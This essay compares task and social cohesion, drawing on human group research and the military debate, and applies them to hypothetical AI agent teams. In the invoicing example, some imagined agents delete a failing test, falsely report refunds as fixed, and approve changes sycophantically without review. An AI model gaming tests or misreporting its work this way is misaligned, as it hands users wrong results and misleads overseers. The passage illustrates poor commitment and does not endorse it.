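# Task cohesion and social cohesion as separate measures of teamwork among AI agents

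## What are task cohesion and social cohesion, and what counts as an AI agent team?

Group cohesion is the tendency of a group's members to hold together. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s in groups such as sports teams, offices and army units, often to explain why some groups do better work than others. Many now divide it into task cohesion and social cohesion. Task cohesion is the members' shared commitment to a goal that needs their joint effort. Social cohesion is liking, friendship and emotional closeness among the members. A surgical team whose members never eat lunch together can have a great deal of task cohesion. Old friends who meet every Saturday to build a boat but hardly work on it have social cohesion but little task cohesion.

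The distinction between task and social cohesion now comes up for AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run code and send messages as well as produce text. Companies have begun to deploy these agents in teams, and anyone who wants to know how well a team works has to decide whether to measure teamwork as one thing or to measure task and social cohesion separately.

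### The definitions in the military debate

Most military researchers take their wording for task cohesion and social cohesion from an American political debate about gay people serving in the military. A 1993 law and its accompanying policy, "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", made openly gay conduct or declarations grounds for discharge from the US armed forces. The law's stated reason was unit cohesion. That same year, the research organisation RAND published a study of the question, with a chapter on cohesion by Robert MacCoun and two colleagues. They needed to know which bonds an openly gay colleague might weaken, so they distinguished task cohesion from social cohesion.

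*Unit Cohesion and the Impact of DADT* (Schaub, 2010) quotes definitions of social cohesion and task cohesion. Social cohesion consists of "the emotional bonds of friendship, liking, caring, and closeness among group members". People in a socially cohesive group enjoy each other's company and choose to spend their free time together. Task cohesion is the "shared commitment among members" to a goal "that requires the collective efforts of the group", and includes motivation to coordinate as a team.

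The second definition requires a goal that requires everyone's contribution, so four people who each stuff their own pile of envelopes barely qualify, however keen they are. It also covers the motivation to coordinate rather than how well people coordinate.

MacCoun also argued that openly gay colleagues, if they had any effect, would most likely affect social cohesion and not task cohesion. It therefore mattered which of the two drives performance. Many researchers have found that task cohesion predicts performance better, and MacCoun, Kier and Belkin (2006), in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation In Combat?*, argued against the view that social cohesion decides how units perform. Schaub disagreed, but both sides used the same two definitions, and RAND's *Sexual Orientation and U.S. Military Personnel Policy*, the 2010 update of the 1993 study, kept them almost word for word.

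### One force, three components

Task and social cohesion build on an older idea of cohesiveness, which the social psychologist Leon Festinger described in 1950 as the "resultant forces" that keep members from leaving a group. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) reports that Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back named three sources of this force: attraction between members, commitment to the group's task, and pride in the group's status. In physics, a resultant is the sum of all the forces acting on something, so it doesn't show which source supplied the force. Schachter wrote in 1951 that greater cohesiveness has identical consequences whether it rests on friendship, the activity or prestige.

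Most researchers followed him in treating cohesion as one quantity. According to an abstract by Kenneth Dion in Forsyth's *History of Group Research*, two influential reviewers, Lott and Lott, had equated cohesion with interpersonal attraction by the mid-1960s because attraction was the force that people mainly studied.

The measures of cohesiveness did not agree with each other. Studies from 1951 and 1959 found only weak correlations between its components. In 1989, Mudrack reviewed 25 studies that an earlier author had tallied for and against a link between cohesiveness and performance. No two had measured cohesiveness in the same way. Of the 23 that Mudrack could find, 15 had made no specific attempt to measure it.

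Models that divide cohesion into several dimensions became the usual choice in the 1980s and 1990s and remain so, although researchers still disagree about the number of dimensions. *Exploring employees’ beliefs regarding the potential benefits of virtual worlds* reports that Forsyth proposed returning to a single concept, with its causes listed separately, while Salas and colleagues concluded in a review that cohesion needs at least a task and a social dimension. *Social gaze dynamics in teams* uses three dimensions, adding belongingness to task and social cohesion.

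Mullen and Copper give the best reason for caring which component drives performance: each one implies a different motive for effort. If attraction drives performance, people work hard for teammates they like. If commitment to the task drives it, they work because they enjoy getting the task done, and if pride does, they work because they enjoy belonging to a successful group. A change in circumstances would affect these motives differently. For example, someone who works hard for a friend's sake may well ease off when the friend transfers to another unit.

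Group pride is members' attachment to the group's status or to belonging to it, and researchers have never agreed on how to classify it. Schaub classifies it as part of social cohesion. RAND treats it as a separate factor and notes that people can feel proud of a group without having met most of its members. That seems a good reason to distinguish pride from friendship, and pride often counts as a third component of cohesion.

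### What an AI agent team is

An AI agent team is several agents, each running on a language model, that exchange messages or share files to reach one goal. Ten copies of a model that answer a question separately while a program counts their votes are not a team in this sense, because they don't share information with each other.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) built teams of one to five agents and gave them programming jobs of twenty subtasks each. Every round, each agent received a list of every subtask's status and owner, then wrote a reply. A controlling program searched the reply for commands (claim a task, edit a file, run the tests, mark a task complete) and carried them out in a shared code repository. Each agent kept its own conversation history and had only a partial view of what the others were doing.

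Developers often give the agents job titles from human firms, such as planner, engineer and reviewer. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes ChatDev, a system for writing software, as using a fixed hierarchy of roles.

For example, a team of AI agents might have a planner, two coders and a reviewer sharing a repository to build an invoicing program for a small wholesaler. The planner divides the job so that one coder writes the tax calculation and the other writes the refunds. The reviewer checks each piece before it goes into the final version.

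The human definitions do not fit this team as they stand because they refer to motivation and emotional closeness, which nobody can observe in a language model. Two substitutes are closer to what an observer can see. *Goal commitment*, the counterpart of task cohesion, means that the agents keep pursuing the shared goal, and keep their promises about it, under pressure or temptation. *Rapport*, the counterpart of social cohesion, means that the agents' exchanges show behaviour that is warm, accommodating or specific to one partner, and it does not imply that the agents have feelings.

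*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) offers some precedent for defining social ties by how members behave. It uses formal logic to represent a group's social fabric as a network in which each arrow stands for helpful behaviour by some members towards others.

### Four teams, and a fifth that fails anyway

Late in the invoicing job, one test fails because refunds in foreign currency come out a cent wrong. The second coder has already sent the planner a message promising to fix refunds. It could instead delete the test, and the project would then show no errors.

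In a team that is both committed and warm, the coder leaves the test unchanged and tracks down the rounding mistake. The first coder offers a function it has already written, the second thanks it, and the reviewer compliments the repair when approving it. In a team that is committed but not warm, the agents send only terse messages such as "Refund rounding wrong. Fixing.", "Rejected, see line 40." and "Fixed." The agents don't thank each other, but the wholesaler gets the same correct invoices.

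A team that is friendly but not committed to the task leaves the most pleasant messages. The coder deletes the test and announces that refunds are done. The reviewer congratulates it and approves the change without checking, which is an example of sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy). All four agents then start exchanging compliments about the colour of the company logo. In a team with neither commitment nor rapport, the coder deletes the test without telling anyone, the reviewer doesn't read the change, and nobody answers the planner's questions. The wholesaler receives wrong refunds from both teams, but only the second team's messages would alert a casual reader.

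Researchers have created the same four combinations in groups of people. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala and McCarthy, 2024) describes a 1988 experiment by Zaccaro and Lowe in which groups made objects called moon tents. The experimenters raised task cohesion by offering extra credit to the groups that made the most, and varied social cohesion through training that made members feel either closer to each other or more distant.

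The two were not fully independent. In the groups with induced social distance, members who also had the extra-credit incentive liked each other less than members who did not. Asiala and McCarthy point out that the design had no neutral condition between closeness and distance, and that each person made tents alone, so members hardly depended on one another. Still, the result suggests that adjusting commitment in a team may change other things about the team too.

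A fifth invoicing team could be committed and friendly throughout and still fail because of poor *coordination*. Coordination is how well members' actions fit together in timing, division of work and use of information. In this team, both coders open the same file, and the second one to save overwrites the first one's work. Each has also assumed that the other is handling currency conversion. As a result, the program fails. The team could also fail through lack of skill, if none of the four agents could work out the tax rule.

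Coordination failures like these are common in real agent teams. In one run by Mieczkowski and colleagues, three agents all claimed the same first subtask, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The experimenters also compared teams with preassigned subtasks to teams whose agents picked their own. The median number of failed tests was 4 with preassigned subtasks and 19 without. The models and jobs were the same in both conditions and only the division of work differed, so the extra failures don't show a lack of commitment. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* also mentions that loosely organised agents can take on responsibilities nobody gave them.

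The word "cohesive" can blur these distinctions. For example, *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) calls for agent groups that act as cohesive units, by which it mostly means coordinated ones.

An agent's tone is also a poor guide to its teamwork. In another run that Mieczkowski and colleagues report, 45% of the replies did not advance the work, and many of them came from an idle agent congratulating its teammate ("Great job Dev1 on completing task-9!"). That agent was idle because it had no subtasks left, not because it was slacking. Elsewhere, an agent sent the same terse notice that it was still blocked thirteen rounds in a row. It had already written the code for the later steps and was waiting, so the repeated notices don't show that it was a bad colleague.

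### Would one score be enough?

Cohesion, goal commitment and rapport are *constructs*, which are qualities that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from measures. With people, the usual measure is *self-report*, meaning members' answers to questions about themselves or their team. One questionnaire that Asiala and McCarthy reproduce asks members whether their team "is united in trying to reach its goals for performance", which counts towards task cohesion, and whether they "rarely party together", which counts against social cohesion.

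Two sets of questions can measure the same thing, so researchers look for *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that measures meant to capture different constructs actually do. RAND cites a simple example of evidence that helps, which is that soldiers choose different colleagues for a risky mission than for going on leave. If they chose the same people for both, there would be less reason to think that being dependable and being likeable are different qualities.

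Suppose an evaluator rates each invoicing team from 0 to 10 on goal commitment and on rapport, and publishes the average as a teamwork score. The committed, curt team gets 9 and 3, and the warm team that deleted its failing test gets 3 and 9. Both score 6, though only the committed team should be trusted with customer refunds. Like Festinger's resultant, the average doesn't show how much each component contributed.

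A single teamwork score might not hide a difference that matters. If commitment and rapport nearly always rise and fall together in AI agents, teams like those two will rarely occur, and one score can cover both. If rapport has no effect on anything users care about, evaluators could score commitment alone. Finding out whether either is true requires measuring commitment and rapport separately at least once.

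## Does task cohesion predict performance better than social cohesion in human units?

On balance, psychologists' many studies of people have found that task cohesion predicts performance better than social cohesion does, but by a smaller margin than the military debate suggests. Few of these results come from military units. Most of the evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool earlier studies to estimate how strongly two things are correlated.

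Mullen and Copper's meta-analysis influenced the military debate more than any other. They examined more than 200 papers, reports and theses and kept 49, which contained 66 tests of the link between cohesion and performance and covered 8,702 people. They included a study only if it judged performance by actual output or by ratings from someone outside the group, so a friendly group couldn't score well just by rating itself highly.

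The average correlation (*r*) was .248, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. In a set of 200 groups with this correlation, about 58 of the 100 most cohesive would also be in the top half for performance, compared with about 50 if cohesion and performance were unrelated. The advantage is small but consistent, since 61 of the 66 tests had results in the same direction.

Sports teams showed by far the strongest link between cohesion and performance, with a correlation of .537 in eight tests. The ten tests of military groups averaged .229, even though members of such groups may depend on each other for their lives. Other real-life groups averaged .198. Mullen and Copper suggest that the link may be strongest in sport because standards of excellence are clearest and most widely accepted there.

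The effect of cohesion on output depends on the group's standards, because a group can be united in doing very little. Two well-known experiments from 1951 and 1954 manipulated the groups' standards as well as their cohesion, so Mullen and Copper left them out of the main analysis and looked at them separately. Cohesion raised output in groups with high standards (.269) and lowered it by about as much in groups with low standards (−.291).

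One reason to expect commitment to predict performance better than friendship does is that friends can agree to take the afternoon off, while people committed to finishing the job can't do so without giving up some of their commitment.

### Comparing the components

Few of the 49 papers reported separate results for liking and commitment, so Mullen and Copper compared the studies with each other, based on the questions participants had answered in each.

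They first sorted the questions in each questionnaire into three components of cohesion. "Gets along together" counted as interpersonal attraction, enjoyment of the task counted as commitment to the task, and "sense of pride in belonging to group" counted as group pride. They then calculated the percentage of each questionnaire that measured each component. One military questionnaire, for example, was 33% attraction and 67% commitment. Some studies had no questionnaire because the experimenters had created cohesion themselves. For those, four judges read what the experimenters had done and rated from 0 to 100 how much it involved each component.

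Studies with a higher percentage of commitment questions tended to find a stronger link between cohesion and performance. Across 31 tests that used questionnaires, the percentage of commitment questions correlated at .249 with the strength of the link. The correlation was −.132 for attraction questions and −.084 for pride questions.

These percentages depend on each other, because a questionnaire with a larger share of questions about friendship has a smaller share left for the task. Mullen and Copper therefore predicted each percentage from the other two and kept only the part they couldn't predict. For commitment, this remaining part still correlated with the strength of the link at .199. The correlations for attraction (.043) and pride (−.039) did not differ reliably from zero. In the 23 experimental tests, the correlations were .234 for commitment, .029 for attraction and .183 for pride,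 and none reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The .199 means that researchers who asked more about commitment tended to find a somewhat stronger link between cohesion and performance. It is not the correlation between commitment and performance. Schaub appears to have misread it, since one of his footnotes says that commitment accounted for almost 20% of the variance in performance. A share of variance is the square of a correlation, which here would be about 4%, and even that would describe variation in the results of studies, not in how well groups performed.

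Comparing studies in this way is also weak evidence about people, because studies differ in much more than their questionnaires. Thirteen of the 31 questionnaire tests came from sports teams and only four from military groups. Those four don't favour commitment. The highest correlation, .201, came from rifle teams whose members had answered only questions about attraction. In the other three, at least half of the questions concerned commitment, and the correlations ranged from .140 to .200. Four tests are far too few to show whether liking or commitment matters more in an army.

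Measuring both liking and commitment in the same groups would give a fairer comparison. Five of the studies in Mullen and Copper's data did this, with between 9 and 21 groups each. Commitment predicted performance better in three of them, including a study of twelve college hockey teams (correlations of .784 for commitment and .421 for liking). Liking predicted it slightly better in the other two (.644 against .636, and .084 against zero). I count these results as mild support for commitment, because each study had so few groups.

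Some of the questions also gave commitment an unfair advantage. One question used to measure commitment asked whether members were satisfied with their group's performance. Members of a team at the top of its league will probably say yes, whether or not commitment caused its success.

### Success breeds cohesion

Performing well may make a team more cohesive, rather than the other way round. Mullen and Copper examined this using seven studies that measured both cohesion and performance more than once, 9 to 270 days apart. Early performance correlated more strongly with later cohesion (.505) than early cohesion did with later performance (.246).

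Even the .246 is probably too high an estimate of cohesion's effect on performance. Groups that perform well early tend to perform well later, so if they were also cohesive early, that cohesion will correlate with their later performance even if it contributed nothing. Adjusting for this lowered the estimated effect of early cohesion on later performance to .076, compared with .360 for the effect of early performance on later cohesion.

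One of the seven studies followed ten crews in an undersea environment. Over nine days, early performance correlated at .717 with later cohesion, while early cohesion correlated at only .133 with later performance. Another study, which used groups assembled for research, found the reverse, with early cohesion correlating more strongly with later performance (.300) than early performance did with later cohesion (.100).

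Statisticians disagree about whether comparisons over time like these can establish causes, and Mullen and Copper themselves advise caution. Experiments are better evidence that cohesion affects performance, because the experimenters raise cohesion before the group starts work. The average correlation in experiments was .223, not much lower than the .252 in studies that only measured cohesion. Cohesion and performance therefore seem to affect each other. *Modeling reciprocal team cohesion-performance relationships, as impacted by shared leadership* (2015) supports this with a meta-analysis of 17 studies, in which each predicted the other over time.

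If winning made members keener on the task but only slightly fonder of each other, task cohesion would correlate better with performance than social cohesion, even if it contributed no more to that performance. Experiments are the best way to rule this out, and in Mullen and Copper's experimental tests the evidence for task commitment was weaker than in the questionnaire studies.

### A larger role for liking

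Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003), in *Cohesion and performance in groups*, returned to the question with newer studies and statistical methods. They found that attraction and pride were related to performance too. Schaub reprints their average correlations, which they had corrected statistically:

| How studies measured performance | Attraction | Commitment to task | Group pride |
|---|---|---|---|
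| All measures together | .199 | .278 | .261 |
| Members' behaviour | .315 | .302 | no data |
| Outcomes | .139 | .273 | .261 |
| Efficiency | .284 | .343 | no data |
| Effectiveness | .148 | .232 | .261 |

Behaviour here means what members do, such as how many customers a sales team calls. Outcomes are the results, such as how much the team sells, and they also depend on things outside its control. Effectiveness measures results alone, while efficiency measures them relative to the resources used. Commitment predicted outcomes about twice as well as attraction did, but the two predicted behaviour about equally well.

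Schaub uses these figures to argue that social cohesion matters almost as much as task cohesion. He presents the correlations as percentage gains, in which one more unit of attraction raises performance by almost 20% and one more unit of commitment raises it by 28%.

A correlation of .199 means that a group one standard deviation above average in attraction, which puts it ahead of about 84% of groups, will tend to be about a fifth of a standard deviation above average in performance. How large that difference is as a percentage depends on how much performance varies. If assembly teams make 100 chairs a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a fifth of that is two chairs, or 2%. In the earlier example of 200 groups, about 59 of the 100 most committed groups would be in the top half for performance, compared with about 56 of the 100 groups whose members liked each other most.

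Schaub also says that the relationships are independent of one another, and Beal and colleagues use the same word in their abstract. But the correlations in the table can't show independence, because each one relates a single component to performance without controlling for the others. If committed groups also tend to be friendly, the correlation between attraction and performance will partly reflect the effect of commitment.

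How much attraction and commitment each predict on their own depends on how strongly the two correlate. If they correlated at .5, a regression including both would give attraction a weight of about .08 and commitment about .24. At a correlation of about .72, attraction's weight would fall to zero. For members' behaviour, however, a correlation of .5 would give attraction a weight of .22 and commitment .19. So Schaub is right that newer research had undermined the claim that liking is irrelevant, but his figures make liking's effect look larger and more certain than it is.

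### Interdependence, sport and newer teams

The meta-analyses also disagree about whether cohesion matters more when members depend on each other. Mullen and Copper found little difference between groups that had to work closely together, such as basketball teams (.253), and groups whose members' results were added up, such as golf teams (.221). They concluded that cohesion probably doesn't help by making a group run more smoothly.

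A 1995 meta-analysis by Gully, Devine and Whitney found a stronger link between cohesion and performance where members' tasks were more interdependent. Beal and colleagues likewise found that the link grew stronger as work flowed more intensively between members. Their result seems more convincing than Mullen and Copper's, because Mullen and Copper sorted groups into only two categories and had just 13 tests in the less interdependent one.

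In sport, two meta-analyses compared task and social cohesion and came to different conclusions. Carron and colleagues reported in 2002 that social cohesion was about as strongly related to success as task cohesion. *The cohesion–performance relationship in sport* (2014), which covers studies published between 2000 and 2010, gives a correlation with performance of .45 for task cohesion and .11 for social cohesion. In the example of 200 groups, about 65 of the top 100 teams would be successful with the first correlation and about 54 with the second. The link between cohesion and performance also varied with gender, skill level and type of sport, so the two analyses may disagree partly because they covered different mixes of teams.

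*The team cohesion-performance relationship* (Grossman, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) drew on far more data, with 195 results. Task cohesion again predicted performance better than social cohesion did. Group pride, which researchers have studied much less, predicted performance better than expected.

Performance was also more closely linked to answers about the team as a whole than to answers about the member's own experience, and to answers about behaviour than to answers about attitudes. Grossman and colleagues attribute all of these differences to how closely a measure reflects what the team does. A member who agrees that "our team pushes hard to meet its deadlines" is already close to describing good performance, unlike one who agrees that "I like my teammates". Task cohesion may therefore predict performance better partly because measuring it comes close to measuring performance itself.

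Grossman and colleagues also compared traditional teams with modern ones. Their advice on which measures to use mostly held for both, but in some modern settings the more distant measures predicted performance just as well.

Coaches can't easily change one kind of cohesion without changing the other, which makes it hard to find out which kind helps. *Analyzing the impact of team-building interventions on team cohesion in sports teams* pools 52 measurements of team-building's effects. Team-building raised both task and social cohesion, and the differences between the types were not statistically significant. If a team wins more matches after a team-building course, either kind of cohesion could be the reason.

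### Friendship, comfort and friction

Social closeness predicts performance on some tasks. *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* (2022) describes experiments with weak-link games, in which the group's result depends on whichever member contributes least. Contributing a lot pays off only if everyone else does too. Groups whose members felt closest to each other were very likely to reach one of the better outcomes. The main reason seemed to be what members expected of each other, rather than how much they cared about each other's rewards.

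In ordinary workplaces, cohesion may benefit members more than it improves their output. Sidorenkov and Borokhovski (2023), in *The Role of Cohesion and Productivity Norms in Performance and Social Effectiveness*, studied 39 work groups in 15 Russian organisations. Cohesion was more strongly linked to members' satisfaction and comfort in the group than to how well they thought the group performed. However, most of these groups had fairly little interdependence, and Beal and colleagues would expect cohesion to matter less for performance in such groups.

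A lack of friendship is also different from hostility. Yuan, Yin and Sun pooled studies of team conflict in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*. Their *Online Appendix* gives a correlation of −.28 between performance and relationship conflict, or personal friction between members, but only −.09 between performance and disagreements about the task. Teams that quarrel personally therefore tend to do worse, although failure could also cause some of the quarrels. Colleagues who are merely indifferent to each other may not have this problem, so a low social cohesion score could reflect either indifference or hostility.

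### The dispute over the Iraq War

Most of these studies looked at groups that had little to lose beyond a match, a mark or a sale. Some researchers think friendship matters more to soldiers in combat because they can lose their lives. For *Why They Fight*, Wong, Kolditz and colleagues (2003) interviewed more than 40 American soldiers soon after they had fought in Iraq, as well as more than 30 Iraqi prisoners of war and over a dozen journalists who had travelled with American units.

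Wong and colleagues asked the soldiers a question that researchers had used in the Second World War, about what had mattered most in making them want to keep going and do as well as they could. The Americans' most common answer was "fighting for my buddies". Nearly all the Iraqis said they had fought because they feared punishment by the ruling Baath Party, and their squads and platoons had little or no cohesion. Wong and colleagues concluded that social cohesion is still a key part of what motivates American soldiers.

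MacCoun, Kier and Belkin responded in a 2006 article, objecting that Wong and colleagues had disregarded a large body of research in which social cohesion had no independent effect on performance. They also pointed out that nothing showed whether the quoted soldiers were typical, and that the study couldn't rule out other explanations. In the comparison with the Iraqi army, for example, the Iraqi units also had poor training and weak leadership, and no prisoner reported a unit at more than 40% of its full strength. Any of these could explain why they gave up, whether or not the soldiers were friends.

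Wong replied that the critics had attacked a straw man, because the study was about why soldiers keep fighting despite the danger, not how well their units perform. The Palm Center's *Scholars Debate Combat Motivation Of U.S. Soldiers* (2006) summarises the exchange, though from the perspective of Belkin, one of the critics.

Wong's reply is partly right. The interviewers did ask about motivation, and a weak correlation between friendship and performance doesn't show that soldiers are wrong about what motivates them. But the study also discussed whether the army should spend money on keeping soldiers together to improve their units' performance, and the Palm Center quotes its claim that the US Army is "the best in the world because" of its soldiers' trust. The interviews can't support these claims about performance.

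Strong motivation doesn't guarantee good performance. A soldier who would do anything for his friends may still have a bad map, or may help them do something the army doesn't want. Wong and colleagues illustrate what can happen when cohesive soldiers lack the proper norms with nearly 800 cases of fragging in Vietnam, in which soldiers attacked members of their own side, often officers.

The soldiers' answers don't always separate friendship from commitment either. One said his unit had bickered for months, but when the artillery started, "everybody just did what we had to do". Wong and colleagues take this as social cohesion overcoming petty disputes. It could equally be task cohesion, since people who had been irritating each other worked together when it mattered. Many other soldiers talked mostly about trust. Guy Siebold, a military researcher who objects to the concept of task cohesion,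 regards trust as the essence of cohesion. Trust doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people can trust a colleague's competence without liking them.

Researchers still have not settled what motivates soldiers to fight. *The Call to Arms* (2026), a study of Israeli reserve soldiers, describes the subject as lacking theoretical grounding.

### What to carry forward

Task cohesion is the better choice if only one kind of cohesion can be measured in a human team and results matter most. It predicted performance better than social cohesion in the largest meta-analysis and in most of the direct comparisons. But the evidence doesn't justify ignoring social cohesion, especially for how members behave while they work. It also doesn't show that task cohesion has a special advantage in military units, where the debate started.

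We can't infer from these correlations how large the difference would be in AI agent teams, whose members have no careers, friendships or fear of combat. The timing problem is likely to carry over, however. In the invoicing team, the agents may start congratulating each other because the tests have passed. An evaluator who scored rapport at the end of the job could then find that the friendliest teams had produced the best software, even if friendliness had not helped. To avoid this, the evaluator would need to score commitment and rapport before the agents know how well they are doing.

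## Do cohesion questionnaires keep the two apart, in people and in machines?

Measuring commitment and liking separately requires questions that distinguish them. Psychologists have been writing such questions for people since the 1980s, but the results have been mixed, which should worry anyone who plans to reuse the questions for AI agents.

The most widely used set in sport is the Group Environment Questionnaire, which Albert Carron and two colleagues published in 1985. Athletes read 18 statements about their team and mark how far they agree with each, from 1 to 9. The statements form four scales, because the designers crossed two distinctions. A statement concerns either the team's task or its social life, and either the group as a whole or the member's own attraction to it. The first chapter of the questionnaire's manual, *An Introduction to Group Cohesion in Sport*, has a sample statement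 for each scale, paraphrased here:

| | Task | Social |
|---|---|---|
| The group as a whole | We are united in pursuing our performance goals | We don't spend time together away from practices and games |
| The member's own attraction | I dislike the way this team plays | Several of my closest friends play on this team |

Agreeing with either of the two negative statements lowers the score.

A baseball story in the manual shows why the designers wanted separate scales. A reporter covering the New York Yankees before the 1988 season described mudslinging and enmity among the players. Yet the team had won 22 of its 32 spring games, and one player, Dave Winfield, praised its "really good chemistry". Players on such a team could presumably score high on the task scales and low on the social ones.

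### Four scales, or one?

Researchers check a questionnaire like this with factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Each group suggests an underlying quality, or factor. Haugen, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Norwegian Versions of the Modified Group Environment Questionnaire*, gave the questionnaire to 333 athletes aged 17 to 35, most of whom played football or handball. A model with four factors fitted the answers acceptably. But when the researchers grouped the four into a task factor and a social factor, the two correlated at .875. They treat a correlation above .70 as a sign of poor discriminant validity, meaning that the questionnaire doesn't separate the two qualities well.

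With a correlation that high, in a group of 200 athletes, about 84 of the 100 who scored highest on task cohesion would also be among the 100 who scored highest on social cohesion.

A model with a single factor for general cohesion above the four scales fitted just as well as the model with separate task and social factors. Both scored .969 on an index where researchers usually want at least .90. Separating the four scales did improve the fit, since a model that treated all 18 statements as measures of one quality scored only .831. But the athletes' answers did not support grouping those scales into two kinds of cohesion.

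Some individual statements also grouped with the wrong scale. One about being pleased with one's playing time belongs to a task scale, but it correlated more with statements about the member's social attraction to the team.

The questionnaire's wording may explain part of the overlap. Twelve of the original statements were negative. Haugen and colleagues used a later version that makes them all positive, which had made most of the scales more reliable. But an athlete who tends to agree with everything will score high on both task and social cohesion in this version, which would raise the correlation between them.

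Haugen and colleagues also gave 303 athletes aged 13 to 17 a youth questionnaire, which separated task and social cohesion better. It had eight statements about each, and the two factors correlated at only about .54. At that correlation, about 68% of the athletes in the top half for task cohesion would also be in the top half for social cohesion. The statements may explain the better separation, or teenagers may distinguish teammates from friends more sharply than adults do. The study can't show which, because different athletes answered each questionnaire.

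Other translations have had varied results. *Beyond the huddle* tested an Italian version on 169 rugby, soccer and basketball players, and a four-factor model fitted their answers very well. Three studies of the French version, *Questionnaire sur l'Ambiance du Groupe*, found no acceptable evidence that it measured what it should. A fourth did, after the developers revised the statements to suit French culture. A model can fit well even when its factors overlap a lot. The four factors in the Norwegian model fitted acceptably but correlated with each other at between .66 and .91.

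### "Our team" and "I"

The questionnaire also distinguishes members' views of the group as a whole from their own attraction to it, which matters when researchers combine individual answers into a team score. "Our team shares the same goals" describes the whole team, so if members answer differently, somebody is mistaken or the team is less united than some members think. "My best friends are on this team" describes each member's own friendships, so a goalkeeper can agree and a striker disagree without either being wrong.

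Researchers usually average the members' answers, which can hide disagreement among them. A team whose three players rate its unity at 1, 5 and 9 has the same average as a team whose three players all answer 5.

To detect this, researchers calculate an index of agreement. For a single statement, the formula is

r = 1 − s² / σ²

where s² is the variance of the team's answers and σ² is the variance to expect if members chose numbers at random. On a scale from 1 to 9, σ² is about 6.67. Three players who answer 6, 7 and 8 have a variance of 1, so their index is 1 − 1/6.67, or .85. Complete agreement gives 1. The players who answered 1, 5 and 9 have a variance of 16, which makes the result negative, and researchers usually count that as zero.

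Carron, Brawley and colleagues, in *Do Individual Perceptions of Group Cohesion Reflect Shared Beliefs?*, applied a version of this index for scales with several statements to 192 sports teams with 2,107 athletes. As they had expected, teammates agreed more about the group than about their own attraction to it. Agreement averaged .721 for statements about the group's task and .694 for those about its social life. For statements about members' own attraction, it averaged .621 on the task side and .563 on the social side.

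They had also expected teammates to agree most when cohesion was either very high or very low, because people notice extreme situations more easily. Instead, agreement rose with cohesion. This may be partly arithmetic, since a team can average 8.5 out of 9 only if nearly everyone gives a high answer. Even so, an average is least trustworthy for weakly cohesive teams, the ones an evaluator would most want to identify.

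Salo (2006), in *The Relation Between Group-Level Characteristics and Group Cohesion*, also averaged soldiers' answers, turning those of 514 Finnish conscripts into scores for 21 platoons. Platoons with stronger bonds between peers had higher average performance ratings from their instructors, with a correlation of .64. However, Salo measured soldiers' bonds with their peers, leaders, company and army, and treated each bond as partly emotional and partly about the task. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether friendship or shared commitment to the task mattered more.

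### Is task cohesion just performance?

Salo's approach draws on the work of Guy Siebold. In *The Misconceived Construct of Task Cohesion*, Siebold argues that cohesion consists of members' relationships and their perceived capacity for joint action. He thinks military researchers who use the term "task cohesion" at all should count it as part of the performance they are trying to predict, rather than a possible cause of it.

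A researcher who scores a platoon high on task cohesion because its members work well together on exercises, and then finds that it does well on exercises, has measured the same thing twice. Grossman and colleagues' results raised the same concern about circularity.

Some questionnaires are clearly open to the objection. In *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023) looked for the statements that best represented task cohesion, and one of their top three was that the team had accomplished its assigned tasks to the best of its ability.

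The best reply to Siebold is that commitment and success can each occur without the other, since beginners can be desperate to finish a job and still fail, and experts can succeed without trying very hard. Researchers can also measure commitment before a group starts work, or create it, as Zaccaro and Lowe did by offering extra credit for making moon tents. Siebold's own definition of cohesion includes members' perceived capacity to achieve their missions together, which is hard to describe without mentioning the task.

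This reply justifies the concept, but not every questionnaire. Task cohesion should count as a predictor only if every statement used to measure it could be true of a team that fails. "We are united in pursuing our goals" could be true of such a team, but "we accomplished our tasks" could not. By the same rule, an evaluator can credit the invoicing team's second coder with commitment for leaving the failing test unchanged and continuing to look for the rounding error, whether or not it found the error.

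### Cadets, robots and 134 statements

Neubauer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory or West Point, wanted a questionnaire for teams that combine people with robots or other intelligent machines. They took 134 statements from existing questionnaires for human teams and sorted them into five factors:

- task cohesion
- structural cohesion, which covers norms, leadership and the wish to stay in the team
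- interpersonal cohesion, which covers liking, pride, belonging and morale
- complementarity, or skills that make up for teammates' weaknesses
- resilience, or the ability to adapt and recover

Eleven experts then rated how important each statement was, and the researchers kept 82.

Neubauer and colleagues suggest that task cohesion may be the part of cohesion that applies most directly to machines, because people and machines need joint goals to work as a team. They expect group pride to matter less, especially as machines become too common to be status symbols. Both views seem reasonable, but they are starting assumptions, not results of the study.

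About 295 West Point cadets tried out the 82 statements online. Few real teams of people and robots existed, so the cadets watched clips of such teams from the animated series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. Some of the teams were cohesive and others were losing their cohesion. The cadets imagined that they belonged to a team of humans and robots, and rated how cohesive the team in the clip was.

The researchers wanted statements that meant the same thing to the cadets in both kinds of clip, a property called invariance. Without it, scores from the two kinds are hard to compare. A thermometer that reads three degrees too high only in hot weather overstates how much warmer summer is than winter, even if its readings are repeatable.

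Cadets gave very consistent answers to the three best task statements and to the three best social ones, which were about liking the team, enjoying its company and mutual respect. But both sets failed the invariance tests, so if a cohesive team scored higher than an uncohesive one, part of the difference might have come from cadets in the two teams reading the statements differently.

Only nine statements met the researchers' standard. Four were about complementarity, three about morale, one about whether leaders understand the team's capabilities, and one about whether the team learns from challenges. The last is doubtful, since Neubauer and colleagues also report that it failed one of the invariance tests. None of the nine came from the task or social scales, so the study didn't produce a way to measure task and social cohesion separately.

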